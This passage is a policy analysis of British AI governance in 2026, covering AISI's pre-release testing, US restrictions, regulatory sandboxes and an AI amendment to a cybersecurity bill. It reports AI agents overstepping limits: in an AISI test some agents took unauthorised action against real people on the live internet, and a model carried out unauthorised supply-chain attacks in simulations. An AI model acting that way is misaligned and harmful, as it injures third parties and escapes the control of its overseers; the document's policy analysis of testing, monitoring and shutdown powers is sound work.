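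These simulations used small networks with nobody defending them, and the attacker started inside. The results show that the models can string many steps together, but not that they could break into a well-defended bank.

It is often hard to tell which of a company's improvements are due to AISI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) lists many new protections, including stricter isolation of the model inside the company and wider monitoring of the model's behaviour. The overview mentions external testing of the safeguards but does not credit any particular change to AISI.

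OpenAI also reported that Astra triggered about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. On 28 September AISI published results from its own simulations, in which Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true because the simulations differed, but a government that relied on OpenAI's summary would have missed AISI's finding.

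AISI has also had a serious accident. On 28 July 2026 it set several models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. In 10 of those runs an AI agent, a model working through a task by itself, took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. AISI disclosed the incident and described new security measures on 1 October. Still, an American official wary of sending powerful models abroad could reasonably have cited the incident.

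### US export controls and the summer of 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that officials were concerned users could get around the models' safeguards.

Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models. Fable had been widely available, while Mythos was open only to approved organisations, so the directive affected ordinary customers as well as security specialists. The restrictions were temporary. AISI must have had access to Mythos 5 by 28 July, the date of the testing accident.

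About two weeks after the directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman told his staff this was "not our preferred long term model".

An executive order that Trump signed in June promised a voluntary process through which companies could share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said at the end of the month that no such process existed yet. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary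 tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

Participation may not have been entirely voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC the administration was dictating who could have early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, while the White House maintained that taking part was voluntary. A company that has just watched the government cut off a rival's foreign customers is unlikely to treat the government's next request as optional.

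By this point the main threat to British access to frontier models came from Washington. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, found that regulation had caused most past delays in releasing models to Europe, but that American national security concerns might now be the greater barrier.

### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without British testing

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026. Its safeguards are looser than those of Anthropic's public models so that approved specialists can use it for work it would otherwise refuse. American organisations were allowed to vet the model, but AISI was not. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which drew on a Financial Times report, describes this as the first time Anthropic had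 left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. These statements do not explain who decided to leave AISI out or why. Leaving AISI out did not break Anthropic's non-binding memorandum with the British government.

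The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company, saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that others in Britain feared the US government would end up as the only one reviewing frontier models.

AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as a critical cybersecurity risk, in the same week as Anthropic's launch. British testing of dangerous American models was therefore not completely banned at the start of September. Anthropic may have been more cautious than OpenAI after its experience in June, or American officials may have finished examining Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

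### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

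A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. There is a case for this, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each additional organisation that holds the model gives people another opportunity to steal or misuse it.

The official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and described the arrangement as the policy for every new frontier model. That account is hard to reconcile with the joint British and American testing of models in 2024, but it could be consistent with AISI's access to Mythos Preview and Astra if American officials had tested those models first.

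Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1. But none of these reports gives the date of the request, so Anthropic may have held back Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative before the White House asked. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the release of Opus 5.5 as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

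The loss mattered more for models that were not on general sale in Britain. Once a model is on sale, AISI can at least test it as a customer would, though too late to affect the launch and without the special access developers can provide. AISI could not do even this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain.

### The terms on which access resumed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without running afoul of the administration, according to a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

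Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that Britain would continue to test models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

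The White House did not give Reuters a reason for the change. It may have been part of a broader shift. Trump had long dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but on 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

The British government said very little about the terms. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. It did not name the models, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. It also did not say whether American officials would still test models first, or how long before a release AISI would receive a model.

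The order of testing matters because AISI's "pre-release access" could last only a day or two if American officials still test first and take most of the time before launch. That would be enough for a quick attempt to break the safeguards, but probably not for the company to fix them and let AISI check the repairs.

According to the Telegraph, Washington had permitted developers to share their models but had not told them to. Nothing in the announcement requires Anthropic or OpenAI to submit their next models. Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

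About six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement. Under the voluntary system, AISI had no formal way to object during that time. British ministers had to deal with the problem through diplomacy, and seem to have done so quite quickly.

### Would a law have protected access?

As with the technology deal, restraint on frontier safety did not protect Britain. American officials interrupted its access to models even though it had no frontier AI law and relied on voluntary arrangements such as the Seoul commitments. They cited the security of US systems and the nationality of the companies, reasons that would have applied whether or not Britain had legislated. Ministers therefore cannot promise that avoiding a law will preserve access.

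Not passing a law may still have helped Britain recover its access. Narayan was asking a favour of an administration that disliked foreign regulation of American technology companies, and he might have found it harder if Parliament had just imposed new duties on those companies. No public evidence shows that this affected the decision, but a minister could reasonably worry about it.

Companies might also become less open. They now show AISI details of their safeguards because AISI can help them and cannot punish them. If a bad test result could lead to a fine or a delayed launch, their lawyers would probably advise them to hand over only what the law required. AISI might then learn less about each model, even if it received every one on time.

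The more serious problem would be a direct conflict between the two governments. If British law required Anthropic to submit a model to AISI and an American export control order forbade it, Anthropic could not obey both. It would almost certainly obey the American order, because the US government can shut down its business. If the British duty applied only to models supplied in Britain, the company could avoid breaking it by keeping the model out of the country.

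A rule on supply would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to British users. A rule on development would not have applied either, unless Anthropic had trained or run the model in Britain. Both kinds of law would be most useful for models that companies want to sell widely. AISI would still depend on developers' goodwill for access to the most restricted models, which can be the most dangerous, and a law might reduce that goodwill.

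A legal duty would, however, give a company a reason to resist an informal American request. In September the White House seems to have asked, not ordered, and neither company had a British legal obligation to cite in response. With a law in place, Anthropic could have told American officials that it had to submit Opus 5.5 to AISI before selling it in Britain. The US government would then have had to issue a formal order or back down. This would have been risky for Anthropic, because the government had shown in June that it was willing to issue one.

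The events of 2026 fit both the view that restraint achieves little and the view that a law would make things worse. The most direct evidence would be the text of the American request and of whatever the two governments agreed in October. If Washington made access conditional on Britain not legislating, a law would clearly be risky. If the documents deal only with the order of testing and the security of the models, there would be much less reason to fear a law.

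Failing that, the treatment of other countries would help show whether laws made a difference. Australia and Canada have institutes similar to AISI, but no law like the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. If American developers held models back from Australia, Canada and the EU in September and resumed sharing with all three in October, laws probably made little difference. If only the EU remained shut out, its law might be the reason, but so might the much closer intelligence ties that Australia and Canada have with Washington.

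Britain may soon provide some evidence of its own on whether the prospect of a law reduces access to models. In the announcement confirming AISI's access, the government also said it would look at stronger legal protections against AI risks through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Washington had let testing resume just as Britain was openly considering legislation, although the proposals were still vague. AISI could record when it receives each new model, how long that is before release, and whether the company includes details of its safeguards. If companies start to share models later or with less detail about safeguards as the bill advances, while their cooperation with American testers stays the same, that would be good evidence that the prospect of a law was the cause.

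## Regulatory sandboxes and the AI Growth Lab

While the frontier AI bill stalled, ministers started work on a law that would let them relax existing rules for AI. On 21 October 2025 DSIT proposed an AI Growth Lab, a regulatory sandbox where companies could try out AI products that current law obstructs. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries a product under supervision, sometimes with particular rules temporarily relaxed. The idea suits a government that is courting investors, because it would benefit companies without imposing requirements on those that stay out.

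### How a sandbox works

Most British sandboxes are advisory. A company brings its product to a regulator, whose staff explain how the existing rules apply, and the company must still obey all of them. The Lab would go further and suspend or change some rules for the companies taking part.

One of the examples in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the call for evidence on the proposal, is the reading of medical scans. Regulations on medical radiation make a registered professional legally responsible for each exposure and its interpretation. Software can flag a suspicious shadow or draft a report, but it cannot sign off a scan by itself. Suppose a company believes its software reads chest X-rays as well as a radiologist does. Under the procedure in the government's guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a trial might go like this:

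1. The company points out the rule that stands in its way.
2. The government legislates to create a sandbox for AI in radiology.
3. The company applies to join, as its competitors can.
4. The company and its supervisor agree which requirement to relax, in which hospitals and for how long. They also agree safeguards, such as having a radiologist recheck a sample of the scans.
5. The software reports on real patients' scans. The supervisor monitors the results and can stop the trial at any time.
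6. When the time is up, the government looks at the evidence. Either the old rule applies again or ministers seek to change it for everyone.

The second step could be slow. A regulator can start an advisory sandbox on its own authority, but setting aside existing legislation requires new legislation, so a company with a new idea may have to wait until a suitable sandbox exists.

The last step matters most to investors because a company whose business depends on a rule being suspended loses that business if the rule comes back. To avoid such "regulatory cliff-edges", DSIT was considering powers for ministers to make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation. Ministers draft this legislation, and Parliament can normally accept or reject it but not amend it.

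### The proposal

The idea goes back to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Clifford suggested that if regulators did too little to promote innovation, a central body could issue pilot licences that override their rules, and that this body could take on liability for the risks. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*, warned that a regulator that prioritised protecting people's rights might find itself "sidelined and overridden".

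DSIT softened this in its version. It asked whether central government should run the Lab with help from sector regulators, or whether a lead regulator should run each sandbox. It also dropped the idea that the state would take on the liability. It said consumers would keep their usual rights to redress, so an injured patient could presumably still sue.

Besides medical scans, DSIT's examples included delivery robots and environmental assessments for planning applications. Delivery robots are subject to pavement and road laws that date partly from 1835. DSIT also mentioned professional services and advanced manufacturing.

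The Lab would not be allowed to relax some rules, which DSIT called "red lines". DSIT intended these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. But the list was not quite settled. DSIT left out safety when it repeated the list in its questions to the public, and ten days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, referred more narrowly to "consumer safety provisions", according to Hansard.

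The wording matters because the radiation regulations exist to protect patients. If the requirement for a responsible human counts as a safety provision, the Lab could not run the trial that DSIT cited when promoting the Lab. If it does not count, the red line on safety covers less than its wording suggests.

The red line on intellectual property also limits what the Lab could offer frontier developers. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, the only regulatory complaint it specified was about copyright, and the Lab could not have relaxed copyright law for the company.

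### Responses, and the wait for a law

The call for evidence closed on 7 January 2026. The trade body techUK had backed the idea from the start in *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025). Other respondents saw some value in the Lab but doubted parts of the case for it. DSIT had cited a survey in which 60% of businesses called regulation a barrier to adopting AI. The Royal Statistical Society replied in *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* that the biggest barriers were a lack of skills and badly prepared data, which a sandbox would not fix.

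The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner thought the Lab could be a safe place to test police technology such as live facial recognition. The commissioner also warned that police trials of new technology may conflict directly with human rights law. If fundamental rights are among the protections the Lab cannot relax, it could not remove that conflict.

DSIT had promised to publish a summary of the responses. In June 2026 an MP asked whether the department planned to publish its own response, and Narayan said the insights would "inform further policy development", according to Hansard.

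That month the government launched a more modest, advisory AI Growth Lab for legal services. Four bodies, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the data protection regulator, help companies understand the existing rules. The announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, says that legal requirements "will remain the same" and that taking part does not count as approval. Applications opened in August. *The UK's AI Growth Lab*, a commentary by the law firm Howard Kennedy, notes that companies can sell their tools without taking part and that joining might slow them down. It says they would benefit from guidance on risks that the rules never anticipated, such as chatbots that invent court cases.

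The full version needs an act of Parliament, and the government put the powers into the Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the May 2026 King's Speech. In September the new chancellor, John Healey, promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). On 25 November Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the bill as "proposed". More than a year after DSIT's announcement, the Lab could advise companies but could not relax any laws for them.

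### Did the financial regulator's sandbox attract investment?

The best evidence on whether sandboxes attract investment comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened a sandbox for financial technology companies in 2016. DSIT expected companies in the AI Growth Lab to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox, and said that sandboxes can get products to market 40% faster. Both figures came from a 2023 OECD paper.

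The 40% figure comes from the FCA and covers a wider innovation programme that includes the sandbox. DSIT presented it as evidence for sandboxes that modify legislation, but the FCA can waive only some of its own rules for a firm and cannot set aside an act of Parliament. Its record is therefore better evidence for advice and supervised trials than for the new powers that ministers want.

A 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found a much smaller effect on investment. *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, reports that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox, relative to firms that did not enter. Entrants' probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

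A simple comparison of firms inside and outside the sandbox would be misleading, because the FCA chooses whom to admit and investors might have backed those firms anyway. The FCA looks for genuine innovation, a benefit to consumers and readiness to test, and it accepted only about a third of applicants to its first two rounds.

The economists dealt with this partly by using the fact that the FCA admits firms in batches. They compared firms in earlier batches with firms that got in later:

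effect = change in funding for early entrants − change in funding for later entrants over the same period

Because the FCA eventually judged both groups good enough, differences in quality between admitted and rejected firms should not distort the result. A comparison of participants with similar firms that never entered the sandbox also supported the finding.

Neither method fully solves the problem. A start-up that is ready to test its product is often also ready to raise money, so some firms may have entered the sandbox just as their funding was about to rise anyway. Matching accounts only for qualities recorded in the data, which may not include how persuasive a founder is.

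Still, 15% is far more believable than 6.6 times. DSIT did not explain what comparison produced the larger figure, but the size of the gap suggests that the larger figure mostly reflects which companies the sandbox admitted.

A sandbox can also help its participants without benefiting Britain. The BIS economists thought the sandbox helped partly by giving investors information about firms they knew little about. If investors then choose a participant over another British start-up, total investment in Britain does not change.

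The sums are also small compared with the Tech Prosperity Deal. The average investment in a British AI company in the government's 2025 figures was £5.9 million, and 15% of that is about £0.9 million. Even if the effect carried over fully from finance to AI, it would take more than a thousand such deals to bring in an extra £1 billion, whereas Microsoft alone pledged £22 billion. A sandbox might help British start-ups, but this evidence does not show that it would persuade an American developer to build a data centre.

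### What a sandbox can do about frontier models

In the radiology trial, the supervisor would want to know how often the software missed a tumour. The software might be built on a general-purpose model that could also help someone break into the hospital's network. The model would have gained that ability in training, before anyone applied to the sandbox, and its developer might already be selling the model to thousands of other customers. Stopping the trial would protect the patients but leave the model on sale. AISI is responsible for testing models for such abilities.

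Supporters can answer that Britain can have both sandboxes and safety rules. The government said its bill "is not about deregulation", as quoted in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026). Britain has no statutory duties on frontier developers that a sandbox could relax, and Parliament could add some without changing the Lab. The government's October 2026 Budget package included, as separate measures, an extra £120 million for AISI and a plan to explore a new sandbox for cybersecurity, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The EU, which already has rules for general-purpose models, agreed common principles for sandboxes on 4 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

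Frontier developers could also gain from the Lab. DSIT wanted applications from "global AI developers" as well as start-ups, and one of its examples was financial advice. Independent financial advisers must be able to explain their investment recommendations, which limits their use of AI. DSIT cited research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus did better than human advisers. If a sandbox opened that market, Anthropic would earn more in Britain whether or not the law also required it to submit its models for testing.

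This is a good argument that sandboxes and frontier safety rules are compatible. It is less convincing as a plan for winning investment. DSIT itself listed the EU, the US, Japan, Estonia and Singapore among the places that had announced or set up AI sandboxes, so Britain would be matching its competitors. A sandbox also would not lower electricity prices or shorten the queue for grid connections.

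Critics worry more about the people companies would test their products on. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, accepted that well-run sandboxes can encourage investment but objected that the proposal gave no meaningful role to users and affected communities, even though safeguards might be relaxed during the trials. Healey's September announcement is unlikely to have reassured these critics, because he also told ministers that public consultations are not always necessary.

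A trial can also be too small to reveal a rare harm. Suppose the X-ray software has a fault that seriously harms one patient in 50,000, and the trial covers 10,000 patients. The chance that the fault harms nobody in the trial is about 82%. Ministers could then relax the rule for the whole country based on a trial that was likely to miss the fault. Continued monitoring after the rule changes would help, as would a power to reverse the change quickly.

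Sector trials and frontier safety overlap most in the cybersecurity sandbox, which would support the use of AI agents to defend critical national infrastructure and other systems. A model that can find and repair weaknesses in a power company's network can probably also exploit them. Supervision may not be enough, since AISI's testing accident in July 2026 happened while specialists were watching. Ministers could require AISI to examine a model before it enters the sandbox. This requirement would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but it would apply only to those that wanted to join the sandbox.

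The Lab could also weaken frontier safety indirectly if politicians treat it as a substitute for an AI law. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, noted in its *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025) that the Lab had become more important because the government had postponed its AI bill indefinitely. By July 2026, ministers were already citing the growth bill when peers asked about AI legislation.

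## The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect hospitals, power networks and other essential services from cyberattacks. The amendment would give ministers their first statutory powers over companies that develop AI, while the separate growth bill would relax rules for companies that use it. The clause starts with the developers' British customers, unlike Labour's abandoned frontier AI bill, which would have started with the developers of the most powerful models. An American developer could, for example, come under the bill because an electricity company in Britain relies on its model.

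### How AI agents got into a cybersecurity bill

The bill was not originally about AI. Ministers introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe that first version. Much of the early debate was about criminals and hostile states. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 MPs discussed a proposed review of foreign states' ownership or control of the organisations the bill covers. It also reports that the Lords debate on 14 July began with a reminder that more than 600,000 British businesses had suffered cyberattacks the year before.

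Ben Spencer, an opposition MP and Conservative technology spokesman, had raised autonomous AI in February. His amendment, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), proposed that an organisation reporting an incident should say whether it involved a new kind of failure by a machine-learning system, even if somebody had prevented the failure's effects. The government started to consider something similar eight months later.

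By then AI agents had caused several real incidents. Agents in AISI's July test had taken unauthorised action against people and organisations on the live internet, and in August OpenAI had paused some of its training, partly because of the incident involving Hugging Face. In late August the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, published interim guidance on AI agents. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the guidance referred to several recent cases of "unsanctioned or unintended activity".

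The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written statement on 12 October that Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which agents "act beyond their instructions", and that it could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) did not name a particular incident as the reason for changing the bill. He said the government was considering three improvements: reporting near misses, reducing the risks from AI across organisations, and investigating AI incidents properly so that others could learn from them. The government tabled the amendment a week later.

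### Who the bill covers

The bill amends 2018 regulations that apply to operators of essential services, such as electricity, drinking water and health care. These operators must manage the risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents to a regulator. The bill extends the regulations to other businesses that many organisations depend on, including data centres and companies that manage their customers' IT.

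It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers. Under the bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a company that met all of these conditions:

- it supplies goods or services directly to an operator of an essential service or another regulated provider
- it relies on computer systems to do so
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service
- the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in at least part of the UK

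These conditions do not depend on how capable a model is or how much computing power its developer used to train it. An old, fairly weak model that helped to run a power network could be critical, but the most capable model in the world would not be unless someone used it for an essential service. The bill is therefore a poor substitute for a frontier AI law. For example, it might not apply to a model that helped an amateur make a weapon unless the model's developer also supplied an essential service.

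Peers were unsure whether another part of the bill already covered AI companies. That part regulates certain digital services, including online search engines, without requiring proof that a particular customer depends on them. In August Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to add "an AI product or service" to the definition of these services. They said it was meant to find out whether the definition already covered large language models and AI agents, according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough wanted to add software and digital platforms more generally. Any of these changes would have covered far more AI companies than the designation of critical suppliers, because a regulator would not have had to choose them one by one.

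### What officials could demand

The government and its critics describe the AI clause differently. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government aims to find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. According to Smith, officials would have wide freedom to inspect developers, test their products and order the companies to run their own tests, and ministers could penalise those that refused.

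Both descriptions could be accurate. To find out why an agent attacked a system, investigators may need to see the developer's records and rerun the model under the same conditions. But a power worded broadly enough to allow this might also allow routine tests before anything has gone wrong. That would be surprising, since ministers have otherwise objected to compulsory testing. An investigation after an incident would be easier to defend in trade talks with the United States than routine tests, because some trade agreements let regulators demand source code for a specific investigation.

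Even on Smith's account, the clause would not require developers to seek approval before releasing a model. According to the Cabinet Office, Narayan did tell companies on 12 October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was an appeal, and companies still decide for themselves whether they have the risks under control.

Much of the detail will come later. The bill as introduced already left the security duties of critical suppliers to secondary legislation, and Telecompaper says the AI amendment will also be followed by secondary legislation and consultation with industry. This consultation should matter more to developers than the clause itself. They will want to know how much a customer must depend on a model before its developer counts as critical, what qualifies as a near miss, and whether a regulator can ask for a model's weights or only for test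 results. Narayan promised to work through the proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", but did not mention developers separately.

Leaving so much until later is practical because developers change their models every few months, and ministers can update regulations faster than Parliament can pass another act. But MPs and peers have to approve the power before they know how ministers will use it. Peers were uneasy about this even before the AI clause. In response to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines such powers, Clement-Jones proposed removing a power that let ministers change by regulation what official reports on the new system had to cover. Another amendment in the same UK Parliament paper would have required those reports to consider risks from suppliers outside the reach of the rules.

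Developers might also worry about who else will see the information they hand over. Telecompaper reports that the government's October changes would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An American company would then have less reason to fear that its report of a security flaw might reach China, though the report might still be shared with the US government.

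The bill as introduced set two main levels of fines. The maximum for the more serious breaches was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and for others it was £10 million or 2%. The 4% limit would apply to any large developer, because it exceeds £17 million once annual turnover passes £425 million. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £800 million. The bill also allowed ministers to give directions for reasons of national security, with fines of up to 10% of turnover for ignoring them.

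### An electricity company with an American model

An electricity distribution company in the north of England might use an American model as an agent that predicts where demand will rise, plans repairs and can change settings at substations. As an operator of an essential service, the company already has legal duties whatever software it uses.

The company first has to decide how much the agent can do alone. Heaton explains that the NCSC's guidance distinguishes between agents that only suggest actions, agents that need a person's approval for each step, and agents that act on their own. The guidance also advises companies not to rely on the safety features built into a model. If the agent can only suggest repairs, a fault in the model is unlikely to cut anyone's power, and the regulator would have little reason to designate the developer. The case for designation is much stronger if the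 agent controls substations across a whole region.

Whether the regulator could designate the developer would also depend on how the company gets the model.

| How the company gets the model | Direct supplier | Could the regulator designate the developer under the original conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| It buys access from the developer | The developer | Yes, if a failure could cause serious disruption |
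| It buys a British firm's software, which uses the developer's model | The software firm | Probably not |
| It downloads a free open-weight model and runs it on its own servers | Arguably nobody | Probably not |

Smith says that the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could count as a critical supplier. That is hard to reconcile with the original requirement of direct supply, so the AI clause or later regulations would have to go further. It would also be strange to treat a developer as a critical supplier when it has no contract with the electricity company and may not know that the company uses its model.

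Suppose the agent changes the settings at a substation without permission. Engineers notice at 9 a.m. on Monday and reverse the change before anyone loses power. Under the timetable described in Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the company would have to send a first notification by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The NCSC would receive both. The company would have to report even though no one lost power, because the bill covers significant incidents that affect the security of systems even if they cause no immediate disruption.

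If the company's software had blocked the agent's command, the original duty might not apply. The government now wants operators to identify and report near misses like this. A near miss at one company can be a useful warning to every other company that uses the same model.

The electricity company could report what the agent did, but it probably could not say why. The developer might know whether a recent update had changed the model's behaviour and whether other customers had seen the same thing. The regulator can now ask the electricity company to get this information from the developer, but the developer can refuse unless its contract says otherwise. The AI clause could let the regulator or ministers demand it directly from the developer.

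If the developer refused and the usual fines applied, they would far exceed its earnings from one electricity company. It could instead cooperate or stop selling to operators of essential services, though withdrawing would not necessarily release it from an investigation that had already begun. A developer might also withdraw before any incident by telling customers not to use its models for essential services. Hospitals and utilities would then lose access, while office workers and programmers kept it. This would not obviously make hospitals and utilities safer, since they might switch to an open-weight model whose developer offers them no support.

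### "Anywhere in the world"

Smith's main claim is that the clause would give the government powers over AI companies located anywhere in the world. This is fair about where a company could be based, but misleading if it suggests that Britain could regulate any AI company it chose. In Smith's example, the developer comes under the bill because an energy company or data centre uses its model. The bill would apparently not cover a developer in California with no such customer.

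The clause is therefore a narrow rule on supply, and gives American developers no direct reason to put their servers elsewhere. The rest of the bill affects data centres in Britain because their operators would have to report incidents and warn affected customers. Those duties are mostly about communication, and seem likely to matter less than the price of electricity when a company decides where to build.

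Smith's argument about access is stronger. She points out that researchers used OpenAI's tools in October to find the flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and that Britain needs the best models to repair such flaws before attackers exploit them. The government's experience supports her. Two pilot programmes used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, according to Narayan, who also announced that the government would extend the work. A rule that made developers reluctant to serve public bodies could weaken the defences it was meant to protect. But the clause need not have that effect if investigations are rare and the demands on developers are predictable.

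### The proposed power to shut systems down

Some parliamentarians wanted a stronger emergency power. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if AI threatened a catastrophe. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, backed him. The amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), required ministers to have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure. Peers made a similar call in September and described the power as a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

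A shutdown power would be useful if an agent were running on servers in Britain and its operator could not or would not stop it. It would be less useful against a model running in Texas. British officials could not switch that model off, although they might order British organisations to disconnect from it. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the response that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

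The proposal would probably concern investors in data centres more than the government's clause does, because it applies to the buildings they pay for. They would want to know how long a shutdown could last, whether it would affect every customer on the site, and who would pay for the losses. Clear limits and compensation might resolve many of these concerns. In the statement, Narayan promised plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents but did not propose a shutdown power.

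### Progress through Parliament

The government tabled its AI clause late, at what Smith calls the final substantive stage for amendments. She expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. This was slightly too pessimistic, because the bill returned to the Commons and MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November. But MPs had finished their own detailed examination of the bill before the clause existed, and debates on Lords amendments are usually short.

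The bill was not yet law on 5 December because the two Houses had not agreed on a final text. The Lords were due to examine the Commons' latest changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Its account of the remaining stages deals with warning customers about incidents and does not mention AI. A clause that the government proposed would normally survive this process, but developers would still have to wait for the secondary legislation to learn what they must do.

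### Reaction from American companies and Washington

No American developer, trade body or US official is known to have objected publicly to the clause in the weeks after the government tabled it, and no company is known to have put an investment in Britain or the release of a model in doubt because of it. On the day the government tabled the clause, Microsoft confirmed that it had already left the Loughton data centre project. The site's uncertain power supply is a more plausible reason for its departure than the clause.

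A few weeks of silence proves little. The clause was not yet law, and without the secondary legislation companies could not estimate what it would cost them. Companies often lobby ministers privately, especially when a consultation is coming and a public quarrel might make the rules worse. Large investments take years to plan, so a company that became more cautious in October might not cancel anything until much later, and might then blame energy prices as well as regulation. American officials had little reason to complain immediately about a power that nobody had used against an American company.

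The consultation should provide better evidence, particularly if developers explain which duties would make them stop serving hospitals or utilities. Their contracts might be more informative than their public statements. If several developers began to exclude essential services in Britain but kept supplying them in the United States, the clause would be a likely cause.

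## Data protection law and delayed model releases

It will probably take years to tell whether the AI clause discourages American developers from releasing models or investing in Britain. Data protection law has applied in its current form since 2018, long enough for researchers to measure how often it delayed model releases and what happened to investment.

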